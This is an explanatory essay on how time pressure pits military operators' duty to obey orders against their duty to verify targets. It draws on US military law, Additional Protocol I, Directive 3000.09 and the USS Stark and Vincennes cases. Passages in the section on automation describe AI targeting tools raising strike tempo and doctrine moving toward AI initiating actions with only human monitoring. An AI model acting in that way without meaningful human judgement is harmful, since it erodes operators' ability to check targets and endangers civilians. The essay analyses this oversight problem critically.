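# Obeying orders or obeying the laws of war: military operators under pressure to act fast with autonomous systems

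## The duty to obey and the duty to check

Military operators who work with automated weapons and targeting software have a duty to obey orders and a duty to take care over what they attack. An operator is a person who approves, supervises or can stop an engagement, such as a console crew member, a ship's captain or an officer approving targets. Some oversee autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. Others use AI targeting support, which is software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve but does not fire. Armed forces want both technologies largely for their speed, but the less time an operator has, the harder it is to fulfil both duties.

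Suppose an officer has one minute to approve a target that the software has proposed, a house it has classified as an enemy command post. The officer's orders are to approve valid targets promptly, because the people inside may leave. The screen shows an image and a confidence score, and the officer suspects that the image is old. Getting a newer one would take five minutes. By then the house may be empty, and a superior may want to know why nobody carried out the order. If the officer approves at once and a family turns out to live there, the attack may have been unlawful. This position is the bind: waiting to check risks failing an order or a duty to defend, while acting without checking risks breaking the laws of war or the rules of engagement. (Rules of engagement are orders from a military authority on when, where and against whom troops may or must use force.)

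The officer's minute is a decision window, the time between learning of a possible target and the last moment when acting would still achieve its purpose. Physics sets some of these windows. If a ship's radar first detects a missile 20 kilometres away, and the missile flies at 300 metres a second, the crew has about 67 seconds before impact and must fire well before that. Workload sets others. If a targeting cell has to clear sixty proposals an hour and a proper check takes five minutes, it needs five reviewers working without a break. A single reviewer would have only a minute for each target, even if all the targets were staying in place.

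### Orders and the time to comply

In the United States, the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a statute, sets out the relevant offences. The Manual for Courts-Martial, a presidential order, supplements the Code with procedural rules and guidance based on case law, as the former military prosecutor John Ford explains in *When Can a Soldier Disobey an Order?* (2017). Disobedience is the offence of failing to carry out a lawful order. Article 90 of the Code covers its gravest form, wilful disobedience of a superior commissioned officer. The maximum penalty is a dishonourable discharge and five years' confinement in peacetime, and death in time of war, according to Joseph L. Jordan's *UCMJ Article 90*, a guide from a military defence lawyer's firm. In *United States v. Jenkins* (1996), a Navy-Marine Corps appeals court noted that an Article 90 command must be directed specifically to the accused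 subordinate.

Article 92 covers failures to obey other orders and regulations, as well as dereliction of duty, which a service member can commit through negligence or on purpose. According to the same firm's guide, Joseph L. Jordan's *UCMJ Article 92*, prosecutors must prove a documented legal duty, not just an informal expectation. Dereliction seems the more likely charge for a console operator who doesn't fire in time, because nobody personally orders that operator to fire at a particular radar track. The operator has a general duty to defend the ship and would be accused of performing it badly.

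American courts have not always agreed on how quickly someone must obey an order. In *United States v. Wilson* (1984), a soldier ordered to go out to the field with a truck argued that he had a grace period before he had to comply. The Army's appeals court disagreed, holding that every order requires immediate compliance unless it explicitly or implicitly allows delay. If an order requires preparation, the recipient must begin preparing at once. The judges in *United States v. Jenkins* read the 1984 Manual more leniently, allowing a reasonable delay if a command neither states nor implies a time for compliance, unless it calls for immediate action. Later editions of the Manual contain the stricter rule, in a passage on time for compliance worded much like *Wilson*.

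Even the strict rule leaves some room for checking. A crew cannot carry out an order to engage hostile aircraft until someone has established that an aircraft is hostile, so identification looks like one of the preparatory steps that the *Wilson* court had in mind. An operator who starts identifying the aircraft at once is arguably already obeying. However, this argument extends a case about a truck, and a court-martial might not accept it. It also would not help an operator whose superior has pointed to a track and said to fire on it now.

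A subordinate has even less room to refuse when the commander has already weighed the risk to civilians. On Ford's account of the American position, subordinates must carry out a strike if the commander reasonably judges the target to be worth that risk, even though they might have judged differently. But the officer in the example doubts the facts behind the commander's judgement, because the image is old and the commander may not know it.

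In 1954 a member of Parliament asked the British Secretary of State for War what a soldier should do if he thought an order was illegal. The minister's answer, recorded in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, depended on how soon the soldier had to comply. If the order was not immediate, he could make a formal complaint in the meantime. Otherwise he should obey and complain afterwards, unless the order was manifestly unlawful, meaning that its illegality would be obvious to an ordinary soldier. A soldier who refused did so "at his peril", because a court would not excuse him for mistaking a lawful order for an unlawful one. The minister added that the army gave soldiers no instructions that might suggest they were likely to receive unlawful orders.

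This was one minister's summary of the law at the time, and it does not settle what duties a British operator has now, but it shows the difficulty clearly. Complaining afterwards can remedy an unfair order to dig a trench, but it cannot help the people inside a building that the soldier has helped to destroy.

### The duty to check

The duty of care comes from the treaties of the law of war, chiefly the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocols. Three rules matter most for an operator. Distinction allows attacks on military objectives but forbids them on civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to take practical steps, before and during an attack, to reduce the risk to civilians.

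Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, spells out those steps. It begins with a general obligation to take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and they must not launch an attack that they expect to be disproportionate. An attack must be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. The drafters did not limit this last duty to planners and deciders, so it seems to reach a crew member who had no part in choosing the target but can see that something is wrong and has the means to halt the attack.

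The law of war requires an attacker to take feasible precautions, meaning the steps practicable in the circumstances, to verify a target and spare civilians. A five-minute check is not feasible when a missile is a minute away, so the law does not require it, but the same check probably is feasible before a strike on a house that will still be there tomorrow. The law therefore allows for real emergencies, but less clearly for a shortage of time that a headquarters has created by understaffing its targeting cell.

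More than 170 states, including Britain, have joined Protocol I, and the treaty binds them directly. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined, but they are bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow out of a sense of legal obligation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) included the duties to verify targets and to cancel mistaken attacks in its 2005 study of customary law. The US government has criticised the study's method, but the Pentagon's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions. American and British operators can therefore expect broadly similar duties, though the details are more open to argument for the Americans.

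Lawyers disagree about whether a person has to do the checking. The ICRC holds that the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks must make the judgements the rules call for, and that the design of any AI system must enable them to do so. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but leaves open who or what performs it, and that future weapons might do it as well as people or better. He adds that states differ too widely on the point for anyone to claim that a prohibition already exists. If Jensen is right, an operator who relies on a well-tested system has not skipped the legally required check, because the system has made it. This argument gives little support to the officer with the old image, who has a specific reason to think that the system has verified little because its pictures are out of date.

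### Rules of engagement on both sides

Rules of engagement can push an operator toward firing or toward holding fire. US ground troops in Iraq in 2003 carried a card that required positive identification before firing, which meant reasonable certainty that the target was a legitimate military one. The 2005 US standing rules of engagement state that unit commanders have an "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A crew watching an unidentified aircraft approach may be under both kinds of rule at once. Because rules of engagement are orders, an operator can disobey them by firing too early or by holding fire.

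An operator who stops to think before acting is not automatically guilty of disobedience. The prosecution has to show that an order or duty required action within a certain time, and that the failure to act was wilful or at least negligent. Nor does deliberation break the rules of engagement unless those rules require action. If a rule permits a strike on a listed building, the operator is free to wait unless a further order sets a deadline, even if a superior later criticises the delay. An operator who is obliged to defend the ship against an incoming missile is not free to wait.

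According to Jordan's guide to Article 92, an order that nobody could follow without violating another rule is not lawful, so nobody has to obey it. This resolves the conflict between obeying and checking only for operators who know that obeying would violate a rule. An operator who must decide whether to strike a house before learning what it is does not know this. If the house is a command post, the order was lawful and refusing it was an offence, but if it is a family home, the strike was a mistake that a feasible check might have prevented.

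The Victorian constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey wrote that a court-martial may have a soldier shot for disobeying an order, and that he may be "hanged by a judge and jury if he obeys it". *Their's not to reason why* (Brewer, 1979), an article on New Zealand military law, quotes the remark and calls it rather drastic. Still, it had some basis in the cases. Brewer recounts the 1816 trial of a Royal Marine named Thomas, a sentry on HMS *Achilles* with orders to keep off all boats. One boat kept coming despite his warnings, and he shot and killed a man aboard. The judges unanimously held that this was murder and then recommended a pardon.

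An American operator today risks less by obeying than Dicey's soldier did. Under Rule 916(d) of the Manual for Courts-Martial, which Ford quotes, acting on orders is a defence unless the accused knew that the orders were unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known it. This protects an officer who approves the house as a target in good faith, at least from a criminal conviction. The law therefore protects an anxious officer more for approving than for waiting, since the 1954 British answer and the *Wilson* rule both leave the risk of error with the person who holds back.

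### What automation changes

Soldiers had to make hurried decisions long before they had computers, but automation changes the conditions for those decisions, beginning with the pace. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg journalists reviewed the document for a story that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine predicts that AI will shorten the cycle from sensor to shooter and "increase the tempo of operations". It also predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may well describe present practice, but it fits poorly with the predicted move.

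The number of proposals grows as well. Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams work in parallel, so this average does not show how long any one officer had, but it gives an idea of how much checking a force must organise to examine each target properly.

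Automation can also hide the reasons for a proposal. An officer can ask a human scout what he saw and how sure he is, but a classifier that has combined phone records, images and movement patterns may return only a score. An operator who wants to test that score has to gather separate evidence, and one who lacks the time will find it easiest to trust the score. Psychologists have run experiments since the 1990s on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The new targeting doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight.

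More automation could also ease the bind. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that they hoped better-connected systems would catch mistakes, for example by comparing a proposed target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. Such a check takes seconds. If it had warned the officer in the example that a newer image existed, the minute might have been enough. Whether automation helps depends a good deal on whether a military uses the time it saves for verification or for additional strikes.

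### Approving a strike and supervising with a veto

Writers on military AI usually sort human roles by their relation to the decision process, or "loop". A person in the loop must give the command before the weapon fires. A person on the loop watches a weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own, and can override it. When the person is out of the loop, the weapon needs no human input.

When each strike needs an operator's approval, the weapon does not fire until he or she gives it, so waiting risks losing a target or leaving a ship undefended. When the operator only supervises with a veto, the weapon fires unless he or she stops it. A supervisor who wants to check must either finish before the weapon acts or stop it first and check afterwards, and stopping it may breach an order to keep the defences running. Article 57 applies a little differently to the two jobs. An officer who approves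 strikes has the duty to verify, while a supervisor who had no say in the choice of targets mainly has the duty to cancel an attack that is visibly going wrong. It is hard to say how much a supervisor must notice for this to become "apparent" when the screen shows only a moving symbol.

The labels are also less clear than they look, because they depend on which process is meant. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the process is driving the car, the driver is in the loop, since he steers and decides when to switch the system on. If the process is keeping a safe distance, he is only on the loop. The same goes for a fighter pilot who directs a group of uncrewed aircraft by calling out plays. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, also objects that being in the loop requires no minimum quality of human involvement.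 An officer who clicks "approve" after two seconds is as much in the loop as one who has studied the evidence for ten minutes. He wants the Pentagon to replace the loop with a standard of meaningful human control.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" in its glossary, and it does not use the phrase "human in the loop". Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only those targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself after activation, and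 it counts as operator-supervised if a person can intervene to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 does not ban weapons that fire without a person's approval. It also does not require a human operator in the loop, although a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop" when troops use autonomous capabilities. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

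Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, and so are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided that they engage only equipment. The second exemption is understandable, since a crew under missile attack may have no chance to approve each shot. But the supervisors of these defensive weapons also have the shortest decision windows, and the most senior officials never have to examine whether those supervisors can use their veto in time. The ordinary acquisition process, legal review and testing still apply.

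The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The armed services must train operators and give them a usable display, clear feedback on the state of the system, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The technology must also be explainable to "relevant personnel", which could mean engineers and auditors rather than operators. These provisions do not guarantee that an operator will see why the system chose a target or have a minimum time to think about it.

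The directive offers even less help to the officer who has one minute to decide. It governs weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapons, so software that only proposes targets and passes them to a separate crew and aircraft appears to fall largely outside it. The official who spoke to NOTUS still said that responsibility rests "with the human operator and the chain of command" whenever the military uses an AI tool.

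The directive itself is under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's new title for the defence secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions while keeping their basic structure. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update since then, so the 2023 provisions may no longer be in force.

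The memorandum orders agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, with people able to monitor them and take corrective action. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a hurried revision could compress testing or curtail operators' ability to exercise judgement. He asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly-fire incidents, including any that begin with an AI targeting recommendation. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, and he saw an opportunity for Congress to put the human role into law.

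In a memo signed on 28 September, Hegseth told commanders acquiring defences against drones to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, any official who rejects a request must also give a signed explanation. The memo covers the approval of equipment and does not change the rules for using it, so it gives an operator no new reason to fire sooner.

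Monitoring of these systems after fielding may be inconsistent. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them still at an early stage. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and the audit measured compliance with a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not with Directive 3000.09. Still, an operator with a minute to decide has to rely on others to have tracked how often the system is wrong.

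## USS Stark in 1987 and USS Vincennes in 1988

In 1987 and 1988, the crews of two American warships in the Persian Gulf had minutes to judge whether an approaching aircraft was a threat, and both judged wrongly. The frigate USS *Stark* did not fire at an Iraqi jet, whose missiles killed 37 sailors on 17 May 1987. The cruiser USS *Vincennes* fired at what its crew took for an Iranian fighter on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people on an airliner. Both ships were in the Gulf because Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking merchant shipping. The Navy reprimanded two of the *Stark*'s officers and later gave medals to two from the *Vincennes*. There is little evidence that the punishment of the *Stark*'s officers made the *Vincennes* crew quicker to shoot.

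### Six minutes on the *Stark*

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated the attack on the Stark. The U.S. Navy (2018) has released his findings of fact but blacked out his opinions. In May 1988, the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association, published an article that quotes a few of them from an unclassified version of the report.

The *Stark*'s officers had little reason to see Iraq as an enemy. According to the article, Iraq was practically an American ally, and its aircraft flew over American warships every day. In the previous nine months, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 missions against shipping and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. But a staff officer had warned the *Stark*'s officers in February that indiscriminate attack was a significant danger, because an Iraqi pilot might fire without identifying his target.

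At about 20:15 the captain, Glenn Brindel, visited the combat information centre, where the crew tracks other craft and controls the weapons. He told Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the tactical action officer on watch, to keep a close eye on an Iraqi jet flying south. Brindel later went to the bridge, then left for his cabin at about 20:57. At 21:02 a radar operator told Moncrief that the jet would pass within four nautical miles of the ship.

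A minute later, with the jet 43 nautical miles away, the operator asked permission to send it a standard radio warning. "No, wait," Moncrief answered. At 21:05 the jet turned toward the ship, and nobody in the room noticed. At 21:07 it fired an Exocet anti-ship missile. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon but took it for another vessel. Moncrief noticed the turn that same minute. He had an ensign try to reach the captain, who did not answer in his cabin, and told the operator to start the warnings. The operator sent two at 21:08, the same minute the jet fired a second missile. The first missile hit the ship at 21:09, and the second hit 20 to 30 seconds later.

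The radio call that Moncrief put off was itself a check, because the operator would have asked the pilot who he was and told him that the ship was American. When the operator asked to make the call, the jet was about five nautical miles beyond the Exocet's nominal range of 38, and four minutes remained before it fired. Ships in the Gulf were required to identify themselves to unknown aircraft to reduce the risk of indiscriminate attack. Sharp recorded no reason for Moncrief's answer, but he found that the watch expected the jet to fly past harmlessly and was preparing to collect data for a routine report. The *Stark* is therefore a poor example of a crew that was hit because it took time to verify a target, since the crew did very little verifying in the time it had.

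Three days earlier, the crew of the destroyer USS *Coontz* had prepared to defend their ship against an Iraqi jet without firing. When the jet came within 39 miles, they asked it to identify itself. While they waited for a reply, they turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the launchers for chaff, metal strips that confuse a missile's radar. The jet never turned toward them.

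The *Stark* would not have been ready to defend itself even if Moncrief had decided to. The technician responsible for a fire-control radar and the Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down missiles at close range, had gone to the toilet. Nobody was operating the weapons control officer's console. When an ensign went to take over, he had to ask the ship's second-in-command, who had come in about an administrative matter, to get out of the chair. Brindel believed the ship was at a higher state of readiness than his officers on watch believed it was.

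The rules of engagement did not require any of this restraint. Under the rules in force that night, a commander had the right and the responsibility to take all possible measures to protect his unit, and the rules stated that the Navy did not intend to "absorb a first attack". They also called for graduated steps as a situation developed, beginning with a request for identification. Sharp concluded that these rules were enough for the *Stark* to defend itself without taking the first hit. The U.S. Naval Institute's article says that Brindel had the authority to act earlier, but adds that "Authority, however, does not equal expectation." The command in the Gulf worried most about mines and political incidents, and shooting down a friendly Iraqi jet would have been a serious incident. A crew with full permission to fire may therefore still have good reason to think that its superiors would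 be appalled if it did.

The Phalanx stayed in standby mode throughout the attack. Days later, before Sharp had reported, the military writer Colonel Harry Summers defended Brindel in *Stark Tragedy*, an article in the *Los Angeles Times*. Summers argued that Brindel "would have been derelict" to set the gun to automatic, because it might have shot down one of the friendly aircraft that were common in the region. He blamed the leaders who had sent a small force into the Gulf without adequate air cover.

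Summers had a point about the automatic setting, because it would have turned the Phalanx into an autonomous weapon system while friendly aircraft were overhead. But he believed that the gun was already in a manual mode, ready for someone to switch over. Sharp found that it was not, so the crew had failed to use even manual mode, which was safer than automatic. Unlike Summers, the Naval Institute's article holds that Moncrief should have switched to automatic once the jet turned toward the ship. That might still have failed, because the missiles approached near the limit of the gun's arc of fire.

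The investigation recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief on charges of dereliction of duty over the ship's readiness. Admiral Frank Kelso, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, instead held a non-judicial hearing and gave both men letters of reprimand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark Capt. Reprimanded, Won't Be Court-Martialed*. Brindel retired one rank lower, which would probably reduce his lifetime pension by more than $100,000. Moncrief resigned after about eight years' service, with no pension. In mitigation, the fleet noted that the attack was unexpected and came from a source nobody considered likely to be hostile. Moncrief had also received a medal for directing the firefighting that saved the ship.

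The two men were charged with leaving the ship unable to respond, not with declining to shoot on suspicion. A captain could avoid the same offence by keeping his consoles manned, without becoming more willing to fire.

### How the rules changed

The Navy's superiors nevertheless revised the rules of engagement. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the revision a year later in his endorsement of the *Vincennes* inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The new rules clarified that captains could act once an aircraft or ship showed hostile intent. They stressed that captains did not have to wait to be shot at and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their units and people. Crowe added that the command impressed on every arriving ship its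 duty to defend itself "in a forehanded manner".

Under the old rules, captains were already not supposed to absorb a first attack, so the revision seems to have changed the emphasis more than the captains' authority. Censors removed much of the text of both sets of rules, which makes it hard to be more exact. But a change of emphasis could still matter a good deal to a captain. If the *Stark*'s officers had held back because they thought their superiors wanted caution, their successors could learn from the new wording what those superiors now wanted.

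The Pentagon also made pilots partly responsible for avoiding misidentification. In a September 1987 notice, it told all aircraft in the region to monitor the distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves, and warned that failing to answer could put them at risk.

The rules of engagement also changed for reasons that had little to do with the *Stark*. In April 1988, after an Iranian mine damaged an American frigate, US forces fought a day-long battle with Iran's navy. The cruiser USS *Wainwright* fired missiles at an Iranian fighter that had ignored its warnings, damaging the aircraft. *The Fog of War*, by the Navy historian Samuel Cox (2018), recounts that President Reagan then allowed American ships to engage Iranian warships that were attacking neutral merchant vessels. Until then they could fire only in self-defence. So by the summer of 1988 American captains had more occasions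 to fight and more encouragement to fire early.

### Seven minutes on the *Vincennes*

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced air-defence system, which combined a long-range radar with computers and large displays. Aegis could track many aircraft at once but could not tell what type they were, so people had to judge that. The ship's one working Phalanx was in automatic mode with "hold fire" set, which presumably let the gun track targets while the crew decided whether to fire.

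On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired toward a helicopter from the *Vincennes*. The *Vincennes* and the frigate USS *Elmer Montgomery* closed on the boats and opened fire at 09:43, ship's time. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. The flight was 27 minutes late, and its route led almost directly over the *Vincennes*.

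Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could compare what the crew remembered with the ship's data tapes. The table describes the flight, based on his report.

| Ship's time | Distance (nautical miles) | What the crew did or reported | What the tapes show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:47 | 47 | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" | Civilian transponder code |
| 09:50 | 34 | A supervisor reports a military code, and the crew labels the aircraft an F-14 fighter | Civilian code only; 6,160 feet |
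| 09:51 | 29 | The ship tells headquarters that it intends to fire at 20 miles | 7,000 feet |
| 09:52 | 20 | The captain holds fire, and the warnings continue | About 10,000 feet |
| 09:53 | 15 | Reports of falling altitude begin | 11,000 feet |
| 09:54 | 10 | The ship fires two missiles | 12,950 feet |

The captain, Will Rogers, was fighting the gunboats throughout. At 09:50 a shell jammed in the forward gun, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, which sent books and loose equipment flying. At 09:51 one officer jumped up and said the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Headquarters approved the plan to fire at 20 miles, provided the ship gave a warning first, but headquarters had no live data link and could not check the identification.

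Rogers did not fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, although his air-defence adviser asked him to. The crew had picked up none of the radar emissions they would expect from an attacking fighter, and he wanted more evidence. He then turned his attention back to the gunboats, which he regarded as the more immediate threat, and relied on spoken reports about the aircraft. He authorised the shot when the aircraft was nine or ten miles away. The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet.

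The senior officers who reviewed the case gave three different lengths for Rogers's decision window. Crowe put it at under five minutes, starting when Rogers learned of the aircraft. Fogarty measured three minutes and 40 seconds from that moment to the decision to fire. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the actual window was less than a minute, because he counted only the time after the aircraft came within about ten miles. Crowe's figure is closest to what "decision window" usually means, but Rogers could spend only part of that time on the aircraft.

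The ship's location left the crew much less time to react. Aegis was built to spot attackers far out over the ocean, but the airport was only 47 nautical miles away. In the Los Angeles Times article *No Room for Error in Navy's Mission*, a former commander of a carrier battle group said the Navy had taken a ship designed for the open sea and stuffed it into a lake.

### Correct data and wrong reports

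Fogarty concluded that the military code had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground, and that the supervisor had mistakenly attributed it to the airliner. The supervisor had queried the airliner's transponder as it left Bandar Abbas, using a device that picked up replies from a set distance. The device did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he left it pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were also carrying signals unusually far that day. Another watchstander repeated the query and received only a civilian code, but the aircraft remained labeled an F-14.

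That same watchstander later reported that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting, although his own console showed it climbing. Rogers could not see the climb because the large screens in front of him did not show altitude in real time. His adviser, Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, had the altitude on a small display at his console but did not look. Crist wrote that a quick glance would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. Lustig testified that he had no reason to doubt men he knew to be reliable.

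A glance at the display takes about a second, so the officers could have checked it even in the last minute. The Aegis system had the correct altitude and code, but the officers trusted one another's reports instead, which is the reverse of automation bias. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if the Aegis data had been his only source of information.

The crew's other checks were poor ways to tell an airliner from a fighter. They sent many of their warnings on a military frequency, and some of those on the civilian distress frequency did not clearly identify the aircraft. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency because he was busy with his climb and with air traffic control. The crew also pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft, which usually made Iranian fighters turn away. Airliners do not normally carry equipment to detect such a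 radar, so an airliner would have flown on, as this one did. An innocent aircraft was at least as likely as a hostile one to leave the warnings unanswered, though Crowe counted the silence among the reasons for suspicion.

### A censure withdrawn and two medals

Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. Crist agreed that Rogers had made the right decision given what he had been told, but he issued a letter of censure to Lustig for failing to make sure the information was accurate. The letter was non-punitive, a private lesson that would not go on Lustig's record. Crowe recommended withdrawing it because he did not think Lustig was culpable and thought the publicity meant it could not serve as a private lesson. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported in August 1988.

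Crowe wrote in his endorsement that, in the time available, Rogers "could hardly meet his obligation to protect his ship and crew" and also clear up every ambiguity. He concluded that a commander in combat has to act on the weight of the evidence and must have some latitude to do so.

Rogers stayed in command until May 1989 and received the Legion of Merit when he handed over the ship. The award was for his performance as commanding officer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rogers Reassigned to Shore Duty* (1989), and Cox describes it as an end-of-tour decoration. The Washington Post (1990) reported that Lustig also received a commendation medal and that neither citation mentioned the airliner. The Navy evidently did not think the shooting disqualified the two men from honours for the same tour of duty, but it would be wrong to say that it decorated them for shooting down the airliner.

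The Navy punished officers of the *Stark* and gave medals to officers of the *Vincennes*, though Moncrief of the *Stark* had a medal as well. The crews' conduct explains part of the difference. The *Stark*'s officers left posts empty and missed the jet's turn, while the *Vincennes*'s crew was at its stations and acted on a sincere belief. This does not explain the treatment of Lustig, whose failure to read the display in front of him looks much like the inattention on the *Stark*. In 1992 Crowe told Congress that he had found no "malperformance of a criminal nature" by Rogers. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* replies that military law can hold a commander accountable for less than a crime. The Navy had held Brindel accountable in this way, through non-judicial means.

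### Did the reprimands make Rogers fire?

Some evidence suggests that the *Stark* incident influenced Rogers's decision to fire. Fogarty's report lists it as one of 16 grounds for the decision and includes "the thought of the Stark incident" among the human factors. Rogers's own list of reasons does not include it, although censors removed one item from that list. Both of Fogarty's references are to the attack, and Rogers could have remembered the 37 sailors who died without thinking about Brindel's pension. Nothing in the released report or its endorsements connects the decision to the reprimands.

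The timing also fits badly with the idea that Rogers mainly feared a charge of failing to defend his ship. He could have fired at 20 miles, when his adviser was urging it and headquarters had already agreed. He let the aircraft come about ten miles closer, at some risk if it had been a fighter, and Fogarty gave him credit for the delay. The delay doesn't prove that the attack on the *Stark* had no effect, because without that attack he might have waited even longer or never fired.

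Other captains in the Gulf knew what had happened to the *Stark* and its officers, and they worked under the same revised rules. In the month before the shooting, American ships issued 150 challenges to aircraft and vessels, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft. The ships did not shoot down any aircraft in these encounters.

The closest comparison is with the frigate USS *Sides*, which was about 18 miles from the *Vincennes* and tracked the same aircraft. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, had heard that the aircraft was an F-14. He judged that it was no threat because it was slow, climbing and emitting no radar signals, and because Iranian F-14s had no record of attacking ships. Cox writes that Carlson took it for an airliner, but by Carlson's own account he learned that it was one only after the missiles had hit. The aircraft was not heading for the *Sides*, so Carlson had less reason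 for alarm than Rogers. Still, the two men had the same rules and recent history to consider, and they reached opposite conclusions.

Carlson had read the aircraft's behaviour correctly, but he did not pass on his doubts. He recalled thinking that Rogers had an Aegis cruiser and an intelligence team, and "must know something I don't know". The technology's reputation was therefore part of the reason he kept quiet.

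The attack on the *Stark* and the new rules probably made every American captain in the Gulf somewhat readier to fire. The reprimands may have contributed, since penalties can change how readily people act, but two incidents are far too few to separate the effect of the reprimands from that of the deaths. All the captains were under this pressure, so it can't explain why the captain of the *Vincennes* in particular fired.

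### A captain's aggressiveness, a crew's errors and stress

Several fellow officers blamed Rogers's temperament. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* quotes a 1989 article in which Carlson wrote that the *Vincennes* had earned the nickname "Robo Cruiser" and that restraint was not its "long suit". He guessed that the crew wanted to prove the worth of Aegis. The U.S. Naval Institute's case study describes an earlier confrontation, on 2 June 1988, when Rogers ordered the *Sides* to fall in behind an Iranian frigate that was lawfully searching a merchant ship. Robert Hattan, then captain of the *Sides*, protested that this would inflame the situation, and headquarters told the *Vincennes* to back off.

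The case study also argues that Rogers created much of his own time pressure. He had been advancing at top speed for half an hour when he crossed into Iranian territorial waters at about 09:40. He received permission to fire on the gunboats at 09:41, but they did not turn toward his ship until 09:42, a detail that Crowe first made public in 1992. Cox confirms that the ship entered Iranian waters against standing orders, and adds that Rogers went in because his helicopter had reported coming under fire. Rogers continued to deny that he had been in Iranian waters.

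This is a good explanation of why the *Vincennes* was in a gunfight beneath an air route with so little time. If it is right, Rogers also has a weaker claim to the allowance that the law of war makes for emergencies, since he helped create this one. But a captain's eagerness would not make his crew misread an altitude, and the claim that he was looking for a fight is hard to reconcile with his restraint at 20 miles. Carlson was not a disinterested witness either. He admitted that he was partly responsible because he had not pressed for a second look at the transponder code.

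The crew's errors are the best-documented part of the story because of the data tapes. The men in the combat information centre were young and new to combat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*. Rogers had also moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, and a less experienced officer took over the post normally responsible for checking reports from the consoles. Crist thought this had in effect removed a double check, though he did not blame Rogers for failing to foresee it.

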